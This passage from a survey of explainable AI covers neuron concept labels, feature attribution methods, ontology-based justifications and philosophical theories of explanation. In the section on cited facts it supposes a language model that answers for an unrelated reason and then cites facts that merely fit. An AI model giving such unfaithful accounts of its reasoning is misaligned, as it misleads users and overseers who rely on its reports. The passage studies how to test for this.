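4. They looked up the description on Google Images and checked whether at least 80% of the pictures they found activated the neuron.
5. With further pictures, they tested whether the neuron's activations were significantly higher for this description than for others.

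The program ranks descriptions by their coverage, the share of images that they sort correctly:

coverage(E) = (number of p in P with K ⊨ E(p) + number of n in N with K ⊭ E(n)) / |P ∪ N|.

An image in N counts as a success if the knowledge base doesn't entail that E applies to it. If E is "sink" and an annotator overlooked a sink in one of these images, the image still counts in favour of the description. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) points out that the network doesn't receive the annotations. "Sink" is therefore the researchers' term for whatever the neuron responds to.

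Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed the check with Google Images, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. An earlier study of a different network confirmed 19 of 64. But a neuron can pass both tests and still have a poor label. The neuron labelled "fence" was active for 99% of the fence pictures, but also for 78% of the pictures for other labels. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" was more selective: it was active for 81% of the crosswalk pictures and 23% of the others. (The paper's text defines the second figure in each pair differently, but its table of typical activations fits this reading.) Another neuron got the label "broccoli, cheese", though the network only distinguishes scenes. It may respond to something else that pictures of food have in common.

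Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, extended the method to sound. Their networks identify musical genres or instruments from 57 measurements of each three-second clip. The researchers turned some of these measurements into tags, such as "bright" for a sound with a lot of energy at high frequencies. The tags are therefore closer to the network's input than an annotator's list of objects is. One neuron responded to clips that were "noisy and soft", and another to clips that were "bright" but not "rich".

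In the genre network, 7 of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer passed both tests, as did 9 of 32 in the instrument network. Das and Hitzler consider these shares comparable to those for images, but their first test was less strict. It required at least half of ten matching clips to activate the neuron, whereas Sen Sarma and colleagues required 80% of a larger set.

The largest of these studies, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), examined whether neurons respond to image backgrounds. Some classifiers can identify plants from tiny patches that show little or nothing of the plant. One such classifier could tell crops from weeds with at least 86% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Dalal and colleagues described such patches by measurable properties like texture and edges. They searched for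 descriptions of neurons in four types of network, using 70% of the patches for the search and the rest for testing.

They tried 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a group of properties. About 48,000 gave a testable description, and 13,164 of these passed, which is 27% of those tested and 13% of all combinations. The average pass rate was 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep layers. Properties of edges had the highest pass rate, at 65%.

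The share of neurons with confirmed descriptions did not rise with the classifiers' reliance on the background. It was highest, at 40.5%, for sugarcane images, where classifiers depended on the background only moderately, and lowest, at 19.2%, for cassava images, where they depended on it heavily. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different aspects of a network.

One reason may be that a neuron's label describes what activates it, not what its activation does to the output. The tests in all three recent studies compare activations for different inputs, and none switches a neuron off to see whether the output changes. Even that test could miss a neuron's contribution. Six neurons in the scene network had the label "snowy mountain", so if one were switched off, the other five might be enough to produce the same output.

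### Facts that a language model cites

A language model can receive facts from a knowledge base along with a question and cite them in its answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Singh and co-authors counts this kind of "data grounding" among the ways to explain an individual output. The paper also warns that when a language model writes out its reasoning, it is unclear whether the output is faithful to that reasoning. The same doubt applies to citations, since the model writes those too.

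Suppose a language model is given the original hiring knowledge base and asked whether the company hires Alice. It answers "yes" and cites T1, T2, A1, A3 and A4. A program can check that all five statements are in the knowledge base, and a reasoner can confirm that they entail the answer, so the citation is correct. But the language model might answer "yes" for whichever applicant is listed first, and then cite statements that fit.

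To find out whether the cited facts drove the answer, we can change the facts and ask again:

| Change | What now follows about Alice | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A3, her publications | Unknown | If the answer is still "yes", it did not depend on A3 |
| Swap Alice's and Bob's publications | Unknown | If the answer is still "yes", her name or her place in the list may matter |
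| Delete A5, Bob's publications | She is hired | If the answer is no longer "yes", a fact that the language model didn't cite had an influence |

A language model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next even if nothing has changed, so each version needs several attempts.

Questions about the real world are harder to test, because the language model may have learned the answer in training. Suppose it receives the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" and cites the fact. If we delete the fact, the answer will probably stay the same. We can also replace the fact with the false statement that the capital is Sydney. If the answer is still "Canberra", the supplied fact probably didn't determine the original answer, although the citation was correct. If the answer changes to "Sydney", the language model responds to the statements it receives.

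An answer can also stay the same after the deletion but change after the replacement. Either the supplied fact or the language model's training would then be enough to produce the original answer, and neither test would show which one did. The same problem arises when Alice has two justifications and we want to know which one the reasoner used.

### When a neural network supplies the facts

In the chess system that Ceylan and colleagues describe, the knowledge base helps produce the output, but a query explains only the step from the pieces' positions to the label.

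The explanation can be strictly faithful for the step from the stored positions of the pieces to the label. If we change a stored position and run the query again, the label changes exactly when the rules of chess require it. But the claim that a white queen is on a certain square comes from the neural network, and no axiom in the ontology supports it. To explain that claim, we have to study the network itself, for example by removing the piece from the picture or by looking for neurons that respond to queens.

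The network needs a separate check because its training relies on the correct labels, and many different positions lead to "mate". A queen attacks every square that a bishop in the same place would attack. If the network mistakes a white bishop giving mate for a queen, the rules still give "mate", so the label doesn't correct the mistake. Only pictures in which the difference between a bishop and a queen affects the label can do that. Without such pictures, checking the labels won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the stored positions with the pictures.

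Similarly, if a language model extracts the hiring facts from the applicants' CVs, we can test where A3 came from by deleting the publication list from Alice's CV and checking whether the model still outputs A3.

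## Comparison with feature attribution

Someone who wants to know how a trained model judged Alice's application would normally use feature attribution rather than a knowledge base. Feature attribution needs no axioms, and free software can apply it to almost any trained model. The best-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016), SHAP (2017) and integrated gradients (2017).

### How the methods compute their scores

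LIME fits a simple formula to the trained model's behaviour around one case. For Alice, it takes four steps:

1. It makes many copies of her application with some of the inputs changed.
2. It runs the trained model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It finds the weighted sum of a few inputs that best matches the outputs.

The weights in that sum are the scores.

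SHAP gives each input its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all orders of arrival. In the version that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, analyse, the payoff of a set of inputs S is

v(S) = E[f(x) | x_S = a_S],

where f is the trained model and a is Alice's application. This is the average output when the inputs in S have Alice's values and the others vary. KernelSHAP, a common implementation, samples some of the sets and estimates the scores with a weighted regression.

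Integrated gradients works on trained models that have a gradient, such as neural networks. It starts from a baseline b, for example an all-black picture, and changes it in a straight line into the actual input x. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general formula, which for a single baseline becomes

score_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_j)(b + α(x − b)) dα.

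The score of input j is therefore the total change in that input multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to it along the path.

The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, which for SHAP is usually an average over the training data. Bilodeau and colleagues call this property completeness.

### A trained model that relies on the postcode

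Suppose the company screens applicants with a trained model that has never had access to the knowledge base. It has three inputs, each of which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no": whether the applicant is qualified, publishes in an AI field, and lives in a certain postcode. It computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2 × qualified + 0 × publishes + 0.7 × postcode,

and the company hires anyone who scores at least 0.5. All of Alice's inputs are 1, so she scores 1.0.

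If the baseline is an applicant whose inputs are all 0, the Shapley scores for Alice are 0.2 for her qualification, 0 for her publications and 0.7 for her postcode. They are easy to calculate because each input adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are added. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers, and so does LIME if it keeps all three inputs and fits them exactly. The scores add up to 0.9, the difference between Alice's 1.0 and the baseline's 0.1.

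The knowledge base also entails that the company hires Alice, but its justification cites her qualification and her publications. It contains nothing about postcodes. We can compare the two explanations by changing one input at a time and deleting the matching fact, if there is one, from the knowledge base:

| Change | Trained model's score | Decision | Does the knowledge base entail that the company hires Alice? |
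|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Hire | Yes |
| Not qualified | 0.8 | Hire | No |
| No AI publications | 1.0 | Hire | No |
| Different postcode | 0.3 | Reject | Yes |

We can predict the whole second column from the attribution scores by subtracting the changed input's score from 1.0. The knowledge base is a poor guide to the trained model because it gives the wrong answer for the last row and no answer for the two rows before it.

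However, the knowledge base can show whether a decision meets the stated policy. In the last row, Alice is still a qualified AI expert, so T1 guarantees her the job. The trained model rejects her, which breaks the policy. The other decisions don't break it, since T1 doesn't rule out hiring people on other grounds.

The attribution scores alone can't show the breach. A score of 0.7 looks the same for a postcode as for an exam result, so a reader has to know from somewhere else that the postcode shouldn't count. The original decision about Alice also complied with the policy, although the trained model reached it for a reason unrelated to the policy.

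Attribution scores also depend on which output we explain. Alice's qualification adds 0.2 to her score but cannot change the decision in this example, because applicants with the right postcode score at least 0.8 and all others score at most 0.3. If we compute Shapley values for the decision, with 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject", the postcode gets 1 and the qualification gets 0.

### Single scores and joint effects

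The postcode example is easy for feature attribution because the trained model adds up its inputs. Scores for separate inputs are less informative when the output depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose one trained model outputs 1 only if an applicant is both qualified and published, and another outputs 1 if the applicant is either. Alice is both, and with the same all-zero baseline, both models give her qualification and her publications a Shapley score of 1/2 each. These equal scores don't show that without her publications, the first model's output would drop to 0 while the second's would stay at 1.

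Justifications distinguish these cases, because there is one justification if both facts are needed and two if either is enough. Responsibility scores, many of which are also Shapley values, don't distinguish them. *ProToMEx* (2026) points out that SHAP accounts for joint effects when calculating its scores, but that the scores convey these effects only partially.

Users of feature attribution also have to decide what counts as one input. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group the words of a text before KernelSHAP scores the groups. In the paper's example, the language model GPT-4o mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves steak but doesn't want raw meat. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the model correctly advises against it.

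When the user scored whole sentences, the two sentences with this information scored highest. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", which also scored high. The tool's fidelity measure, based on how quickly the answer changes as high-scoring text is removed or added, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

The scores show that these phrases affected the answer, which supports only part of the user's conclusion that the language model followed the correct reasoning. The fact that steak tartare is raw connects the phrases. A justification from a food ontology would have to state this fact, but the scores leave it out, so the reader supplies it. The language model may or may not have used it.

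### What it means to remove an input

A knowledge base still works when a fact is missing, but a trained model with three inputs needs three values, so we can't run it "without" the postcode. An attribution method has to put something in the postcode's place, and the scores depend on what it puts there:

| Alice compared with | Qualified | Publishes | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant whose inputs are all 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
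| An unqualified, unpublished applicant from the same postcode | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The average of a pool in which half are qualified and 90% share her postcode | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

Each row is correct for its own comparison. In the last row, the postcode has a lower attribution score than the qualification, but Alice would still lose 0.7 points and the job if her postcode were different. If nearly all the applicants came from one area, an auditor who looked only at average attribution scores could overlook the trained model's reliance on the postcode.

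Another choice is whether to preserve the connections between inputs. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) distinguishes the interventional average, which fixes some inputs and breaks their connections with the rest, from the observational average, which keeps the connections found in the data.

Suppose that half the applicants live in the favoured postcode, that exactly the same people publish in AI, and that half of each group is qualified. With the interventional average, Alice's scores are 0.1 for her qualification, 0 for her publications and 0.35 for her postcode. With the observational average, her publications and postcode get 0.175 each. The trained model gives publications a weight of zero, but in this pool, knowing whether someone publishes tells you whether they live in the favoured postcode. The observational scores fairly describe what the inputs indicate about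 the output, but they mislead anyone who wants to know which inputs the trained model uses.

Explanations from a knowledge base also involve some choices, such as whether to treat the axioms as fixed, but they don't require deciding how to represent a missing fact.

### Stability

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so their scores for the same case can differ between runs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation while testing the effect of splitting age, a continuous input, into bands. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP.

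Changing how age was represented altered its KernelSHAP score by more than the random variation in all six of Patel's conditions, but altered its LIME score by that much in only two. Between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores with no change in the predicted class. But the importance ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so a reader who looks only at the ranking would rarely notice a difference.

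LIME can still be more stable than SHAP by another measure. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared how much the scores change between similar patients. On heart disease data, the average was 0.16 for LIME and 1.76 for SHAP, where lower is more stable. On thyroid cancer data, the averages were much closer, at 1.65 for LIME and 1.97 for SHAP.

Retraining causes a different kind of instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a lender whose data includes two closely correlated inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio. If the lender trains the same kind of model 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income as the most important input in about half of the runs and debt-to-income ratio in the other half. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

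They also prove that some instability is unavoidable. Suppose two inputs are so similar that training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put the inputs in opposite orders, while a stable ranking has to treat them the same way for both models. A tie would be stable, but a complete ranking doesn't allow ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

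Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces the share of reversed rankings to below 1% and ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. The average is useful to someone who wants to know what the data supports. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, because it describes all the models and only one of them made the decision.

The theorem doesn't show that the original scores were wrong. If one trained model relies on the postcode and its successor relies on the distance to the office, audits of the two should give different results. A cautious conclusion is that an audit covers only the trained model it examined, so the company has to repeat it after retraining. Caraker and colleagues go further and call audits for indirect discrimination "provably unreliable" when inputs are correlated.

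A knowledge base doesn't have this problem, because its complete set of justifications stays the same until someone edits it. A single justification is less stable, since it can vary with the order of deletions or how the axioms are written, much as Patel's age bands changed the scores without changing most predictions.

### Cost and the knowledge required

Computing exact Shapley values requires the payoff of every set of inputs. Alice's three inputs form eight sets, but 20 inputs form more than a million. Dwiyanti and colleagues describe a faster, polynomial-time method that computes exact values for decision trees and combinations of them. For other trained models, people usually estimate the values.

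Even estimates can take a lot of computation. Boyle and colleagues use an implementation of KernelSHAP that takes up to 2n + 2,048 samples for n inputs, and their tool generates ten language model responses to each sample. A text with 20 parts could therefore need 20,880 responses. Their interactive version takes fewer samples to shorten the wait for users.

Finding one justification is usually quick, but people must first write the axioms and facts, which takes most of the effort. To explain a trained model, someone also has to connect its inputs to the ontology's concepts. Confalonieri and Guizzardi consider this one of the main challenges in the field. Software can suggest matches with existing ontologies, but people have to supervise the process and adjust the results.

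Feature attribution requires much less preparation than ontology-based explanation. LIME and SHAP need only the trained model's outputs and some data to vary the inputs, and integrated gradients also needs the model's gradients. Users need expertise afterwards to choose a suitable baseline and judge whether a large score is a problem.

### Criticisms of attribution and the replies

One early criticism was that some methods hardly depend on the trained model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and co-authors randomised the weights of image classifiers and compared the highlighted regions before and after. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced similar highlights even when the network's upper layers were random. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021 that some of these results may be due to the tasks in the experiment rather than the methods.

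The knowledge base's explanation of Alice's job would fail the same test. If we replaced the postcode model's weights with random numbers, the Shapley scores would change, but the justification would still be her qualification and publications.

Bilodeau and colleagues raised a more general problem in 2022. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the input will increase the output, though people often read it that way. Suppose a model's score rises steadily from 0.1 for an applicant with no experience to 0.9 for one with ten years, then falls by 0.1 for each further year. An applicant with 12 years scores 0.7. Compared with a baseline of no experience, those 12 years get an attribution of +0.6, but a thirteenth year would lower the applicant's score.

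Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a score from any complete and linear attribution method is no better than a random guess at whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the model's output. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The proof uses the fact that a flexible trained model can behave one way near the case being explained and quite differently further away. Changing the model's behaviour far from the case can therefore give an input any score without affecting what happens near the case.

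Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard datasets to see whether attribution methods work better on real trained models than in the worst case. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying whether to raise or lower an input and at detecting which inputs the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method tested was comparable to guessing.

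The theorem doesn't apply if the trained model is known to be a plain weighted sum, which is why the scores in the postcode example are reliable. Gradients still give the right answer for very small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what we want to know and running the trained model on suitably changed inputs. For the experienced applicant, this means entering 13 years and looking at the result. In 2026, Caraker and colleagues' theorem added the problem of stability across retraining.

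Another group of researchers compared Shapley scores with a logical definition of relevance. Létoffé and colleagues look for a smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. These sets resemble minimal supports, with "guarantees the output" in place of "entails the answer". (Researchers call them "abductive explanations", but they explain an output that the trained model did give, unlike the abductive hypotheses for missing answers.)

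Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output is 1 whenever input 1 is 1, so input 1 guarantees the output in the first row and input 2 is irrelevant. SHAP suggests the opposite, giving input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 0.25. The average output is 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1 with input 1 fixed, 1.25 with input 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Input 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, while input 2 adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second. Each score is the average of that input's two contributions.

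The first examples of this kind come from two 2023 papers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* showed that a relevant input can score 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proved that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of inputs. Both papers used exact Shapley values, so taking more samples would not have helped.

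Although input 2 doesn't affect the output in this case, its SHAP score is an average that also reflects the large difference it makes when input 1 is 0. This is a reasonable justification for the calculation, but someone who reads the scores as a ranking of what mattered to this output would start by checking the wrong input.

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but basing the payoff on the logical definition of an explanation (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). Their definition avoids all the known misleading cases. For instance, if the payoff is 1 when a set of inputs guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, input 1 scores 1 and input 2 scores 0. This is the 0/1 score for facts, applied to a trained model's inputs.

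The corrected scores can be much harder to compute, because guaranteeing an output means checking that no combination of the other inputs changes it. Létoffé and colleagues identify families of classifiers for which the calculation is feasible. They also propose a change to existing SHAP software that removes some of the known problems with almost no extra computation.

### What user studies have found

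*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether attribution helps people. Its 335 online participants predicted the outputs of trained models that classified wines, forests or people's incomes from five attributes. Some saw no explanations, some saw only how important each attribute was, and others saw attribution scores that also gave the direction of each attribute's effect. All participants practised on ten cases per session before the test.

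The exact results varied between datasets, but people who had attribution scores during the test predicted the outputs significantly better than people who had never seen explanations, and slightly better than people who saw importance without direction. Those who had practised with either kind of explanation also did better when tested without one, so they had learned something about the trained models.

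The first of these results is less impressive given how people used the scores. In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone who saw attribution scores added them up and chose the class with the larger total. In the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of human reasoning to the answers, leaving out the roughly 14% of participants who seemed to answer at random, and again matched everyone with attribution scores to this strategy. SHAP scores add up to the output minus the baseline by design, so a person can predict the output from them without knowing anything about wine or the trained model. Without the scores, only 32% to 65% of those who had practised with them still used the adding strategy.

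Boyle and colleagues tested their tool for grouping words with ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning. The novices rated it 6.3 out of 7 for helping them understand the language model, and the experienced users rated it 5.8. Four experts then compared the resulting explanations with automatic ones. In 64% of comparisons they preferred the explanations people had made with the tool, in 28% those from a method called MExGen, and in 8% those from a version of SHAP. This suggests that sensible units matter to readers, although only four experts made the comparisons.

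Dwiyanti and colleagues added text written by a language model to SHAP charts for a classifier that predicts liver disease. Users rated the charts with text as more understandable than the charts alone, but these ratings measure how clear the explanations seemed, not what users learned. Corrales and colleagues report satisfaction scores for SHAP, LIME and a third method, but the scores came from a language model that simulated users.

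None of these studies gave people both attribution scores and knowledge-base explanations for the same task. The studies of proofs didn't either, and their results can't be compared with those of the other studies, because following a logical argument and predicting a classifier's output are different skills. So these studies provide no direct evidence that either approach helps people more. As in the postcode example, a fair test would have to include questions about both what the trained model would do if an input changed and whether its decision meets the policy.

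### Combining attribution with ontologies

An ontology can make attribution scores easier to read by grouping inputs under broader concepts. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a model that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. The explanation for a doctor mentions asymptomatic chest pain, an "upsloping" peak segment (a feature of the patient's heart tracing) and a probability of 89%. In their ontology, the chest pain and the peak segment together define high blood pressure, so the explanation for a patient mentions high blood pressure and a high risk.

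The simpler explanation can mislead because it cites blood pressure, while the explanation it replaces cites chest pain and a heart tracing. A patient might reasonably conclude that blood pressure medication would lower the predicted risk, but the prediction would change only if the trained model's inputs changed.

Scores also depend on whether inputs are grouped before or after scoring. Suppose a trained model hires only applicants who are qualified, published and from the right postcode. Each input has a Shapley score of 1/3. If an ontology places qualifications and publications under "merit", we could add their scores and give merit 2/3. Or we could treat merit as a single input, in which case merit and the postcode get 1/2 each. The postcode seems more important in the second version, although the model is the same.

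Another combination uses an ontology to simplify a decision tree. The tree imitates the trained model through a set of yes-or-no questions that people can read from top to bottom. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe an algorithm that uses the ontology to help choose the questions, preferring more general concepts. They report that this makes the trees easier to understand.

In the loan example, the tree built with the ontology splits on different features from the tree built without it. Both trees are meant to explain the same trained model, so readers can't assume that the features in either tree are the ones the model relied on. Like a reverse-engineered query, a tree that matches the model's outputs must still be tested by changing the inputs.

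An ontology can also describe the explanations themselves. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2023) lets system designers record an output, the method that produced it, the user's question and the explanation. It defines 15 types of explanation by what they contain. A contrastive explanation, for instance, needs the facts that led to the output and a foil that would have led to a different output. A reasoner uses these definitions to label each stored explanation.

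In one example, the ontology's designers use data on applications for home-equity credit. A data scientist, a loan officer and a customer each ask a different question, and the designers run a different explanation method for each. The data scientist gets general rules for approval, the loan officer gets typical customers, and the customer gets the factors behind the decision and those that would reverse it. The reasoner labels these as data, case-based and contrastive explanations, respectively. Querying the knowledge base for the factors that contribute most to an applicant's approval returns the number of satisfactory trades and a risk estimate.

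Designers can also query the ontology before they build anything. A query for the kinds of AI that can generate a trace of their reasoning returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees. For a user who wants numerical evidence, the recommended explanation is a statistical one.

We could store Alice's attribution scores in the same way, along with the baseline, and query for every applicant whose postcode scored above 0.5. An auditor would find this query useful, particularly if the knowledge base also contained the hiring policy. But its answers would depend on the quality of the stored scores. If someone had computed Alice's scores with a baseline from her own postcode, the query would miss her, and the reasoner would give the misleading explanation the same label as a sound one.

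Chari and colleagues evaluated the ontology mainly by showing that it could answer a list of such queries, and a small panel of system designers from their own laboratory judged whether the queries were useful. They did not test whether the labels help the people who receive the explanations. Clinicians in their earlier panels had preferred explanations connected to broader medical knowledge over ones that covered only the data and the workings of the AI. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes a later system, MetaExplainer, which uses the ontology to break down a user's question, pass it to suitable explanation methods and combine their results into one answer.

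## When deriving a conclusion explains it

Ceylan and colleagues describe answering queries through an ontology as "fully interpretable" because it is a form of logical entailment. They didn't arrive at this description by testing software. Written out in full, the argument seems to be:

1. Every answer the system returns is a statement that the knowledge base entails.
2. Whenever a knowledge base entails an answer, some minimal set of facts is enough, together with the rules, for the answer to follow.
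3. Such a set explains why the answer holds.
4. A system is fully interpretable if every answer it returns has an explanation of this kind.
5. Answering queries through an ontology is therefore fully interpretable.

Step 1 is true if the software works correctly. Step 2 is mathematically true because the deletion algorithm always finds such a set. Step 4 is partly a decision about how to use the word. The argument depends mostly on step 3, because facts can establish an answer without explaining it.

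In their university example, Ceylan and colleagues treat Matthew's membership of the computer science department as part of a reason why the university has a professor. But nobody at the university would explain the professor's presence by pointing to Matthew, because the professor would still be there if Matthew left.

### Explanation as derivation from laws

The idea that deriving something explains it has a long history in philosophy. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then rises when the heat reaches it, since it expands more than the glass did.

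This explanation has two kinds of statement. Some describe particular conditions, such as the hot water and the mercury in the tube, and others are general laws about heat and expansion. If C₁, …, Cₖ are the conditions, L₁, …, Lᵣ are the laws and E describes what happened, then

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊨ E.

The justification for hiring Alice has the same form. A1, A3 and A4 are the conditions, T1 and T2 take the place of the laws, and E is Hired(Alice). Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation, and the justification meets most of them:

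| Requirement | Justification for Hired(Alice) |
|---|---|
| E follows logically from the explanation. | Met, by the definition of a justification. |
| The explanation contains general laws, and the derivation needs them. | T1 and T2 are general, and the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Whether they are laws is less clear. |
| Observation or experiment could in principle test the explanation. | Met. Someone could check Alice's publications and the company's hiring record. |
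| The statements in the explanation are true. | Not guaranteed. A justification can contain false facts and axioms. |

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that an explanation's premises have strong evidence, not that they be true. They rejected this because an explanation would then be correct until someone found evidence against it, and incorrect afterwards. They thought it more natural to conclude that it had never been correct. So if Alice's publication record is a clerical error, the justification never explained why the company hired her.

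The requirement about laws is harder to apply because it depends on distinguishing laws from accidental generalizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two of Hempel's examples. It is a law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure. If every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, that is an accident, so we can't explain a man's baldness by his seat on the board. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to define the difference, and no later definition has won general acceptance.

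In an ontology, both statements would use the same symbol, ⊑. If a consultant wrote T1 to fit the people already on the staff, it is more like the statement about the school board. A justification can also lack any general statement, for example when it consists of a single stored fact.

The minimal supports that Ceylan and colleagues study always leave out the general statements. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar case, in which someone says a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. They consider this explanation incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. With a minimal support, the ontology supplies the missing general statements. Ceylan and colleagues suggest that future work could study explanations that include them.

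Hempel and Oppenheim thought that anyone who had an adequate explanation of an event beforehand could have used it to predict the event. In Hempel's later words, such an explanation shows that the event "was to be expected". A justification does this very well, but excellent grounds for expecting an event may not be the reason it happened.

### A flagpole and some hexed salt

Suppose a flagpole of height h stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Its shadow has length s = h / tan θ, so anyone who knows the angle can calculate the shadow from the height or the height from the shadow. At 45° the two lengths are equal. We can write each calculation as a small knowledge base, where Tall10 means "is ten metres tall", Shadow10 means "casts a ten-metre shadow" and Sun45 means "stands in sunlight at 45°".

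| | Deriving the shadow | Deriving the height |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | Tall10 ⊓ Sun45 ⊑ Shadow10 | Shadow10 ⊓ Sun45 ⊑ Tall10 |
| Facts | Tall10(pole), Sun45(pole) | Shadow10(pole), Sun45(pole) |
| Conclusion | Shadow10(pole) | Tall10(pole) |

Each conclusion has one justification, consisting of the axiom and both facts. The height of the pole explains its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

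Minimality doesn't help, because it only removes statements the derivation doesn't require, and deriving the height from the shadow requires the shadow. Adding the axiom from the other column makes no difference either.

*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) applies a similar example from Aristotle to AI. Celestial bodies that don't twinkle are nearby, and the planets don't twinkle, so the planets are nearby. This argument gives what Aristotle called knowledge *that* the planets are nearby, but not knowledge *why*, because their nearness is what stops them from twinkling. An ontology could cover both directions with a single ≡ axiom, stating that the nearby celestial bodies are exactly the ones that don't twinkle, but the axiom wouldn't show which direction is explanatory.

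Such derivations are common in medical knowledge bases, because diagnosis involves inferring causes from their effects. MYCIN's RULE009 uses an organism's stain result and shape as evidence that it is *Neisseria*, but neither caused it to be *Neisseria*.

The other example is from Henry Kyburg. A witch touches some table salt with her wand, and the salt dissolves when someone puts it in water, as all hexed salt does. The knowledge base has one axiom and three facts:

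- H1: Salt ⊓ Hexed ⊓ InWater ⊑ Dissolves
- Salt(s), Hexed(s), InWater(s)

The only justification for Dissolves(s) contains all four statements. If we delete Hexed(s), the conclusion no longer follows, so the hexing counts as essential under both minimality and the removal test.

This case is easier to repair than the flagpole. Suppose someone adds H2, the axiom that all salt dissolves in water:

Salt ⊓ InWater ⊑ Dissolves.

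The only minimal support is now {Salt(s), InWater(s)}, because the ontology stays fixed and the hexing is superfluous. But H1 and the three facts are still a justification, because together they entail the conclusion and removing any of the four would break the entailment. If the deletion algorithm tries H2 first, it will remove H2 and return this old justification, which includes the hexing.

Laconic justifications, which trim axioms to the parts that a conclusion needs, don't solve the problem when H1 is the only axiom. Removing "hexed" from H1 turns a claim about hexed salt into a stronger claim about all salt, which the knowledge base doesn't entail. The explanation omits the hexing only if someone has discovered that ordinary salt dissolves too and added this to the ontology.

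### What a derivation might need as well

Some philosophers respond to these examples by saying that explanation requires derivation from laws plus something else. Others think that derivation was never necessary. Michael Scriven pointed out that we can explain a spilled inkwell by saying that someone's knee hit the desk, without deriving anything from a law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock caused the spill is tacitly claiming that a law connects the two.

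Michael Strevens's theory is particularly close to work on justifications. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, the premises must entail the event in a way that mirrors how its causes led to it. We then drop any premise that the entailment doesn't need, and replace a premise with a weaker one if that is still sufficient. Finding a justification involves much the same pruning, but nothing ensures that the derivation follows the causes.

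It is also possible to write the causes into the logic. Eelink and colleagues build on work by Alexander Bochman, who uses a second symbol, ⇒, for derivations that explain. In their example, a sensor turns on a sprinkler beside a road when the weather is sunny:

| Causal rule | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| cloudy ⇒ rain | Cloudy weather causes rain. |
| ¬cloudy ⇒ sprinkler | Sunny weather causes the sprinkler to be on. |
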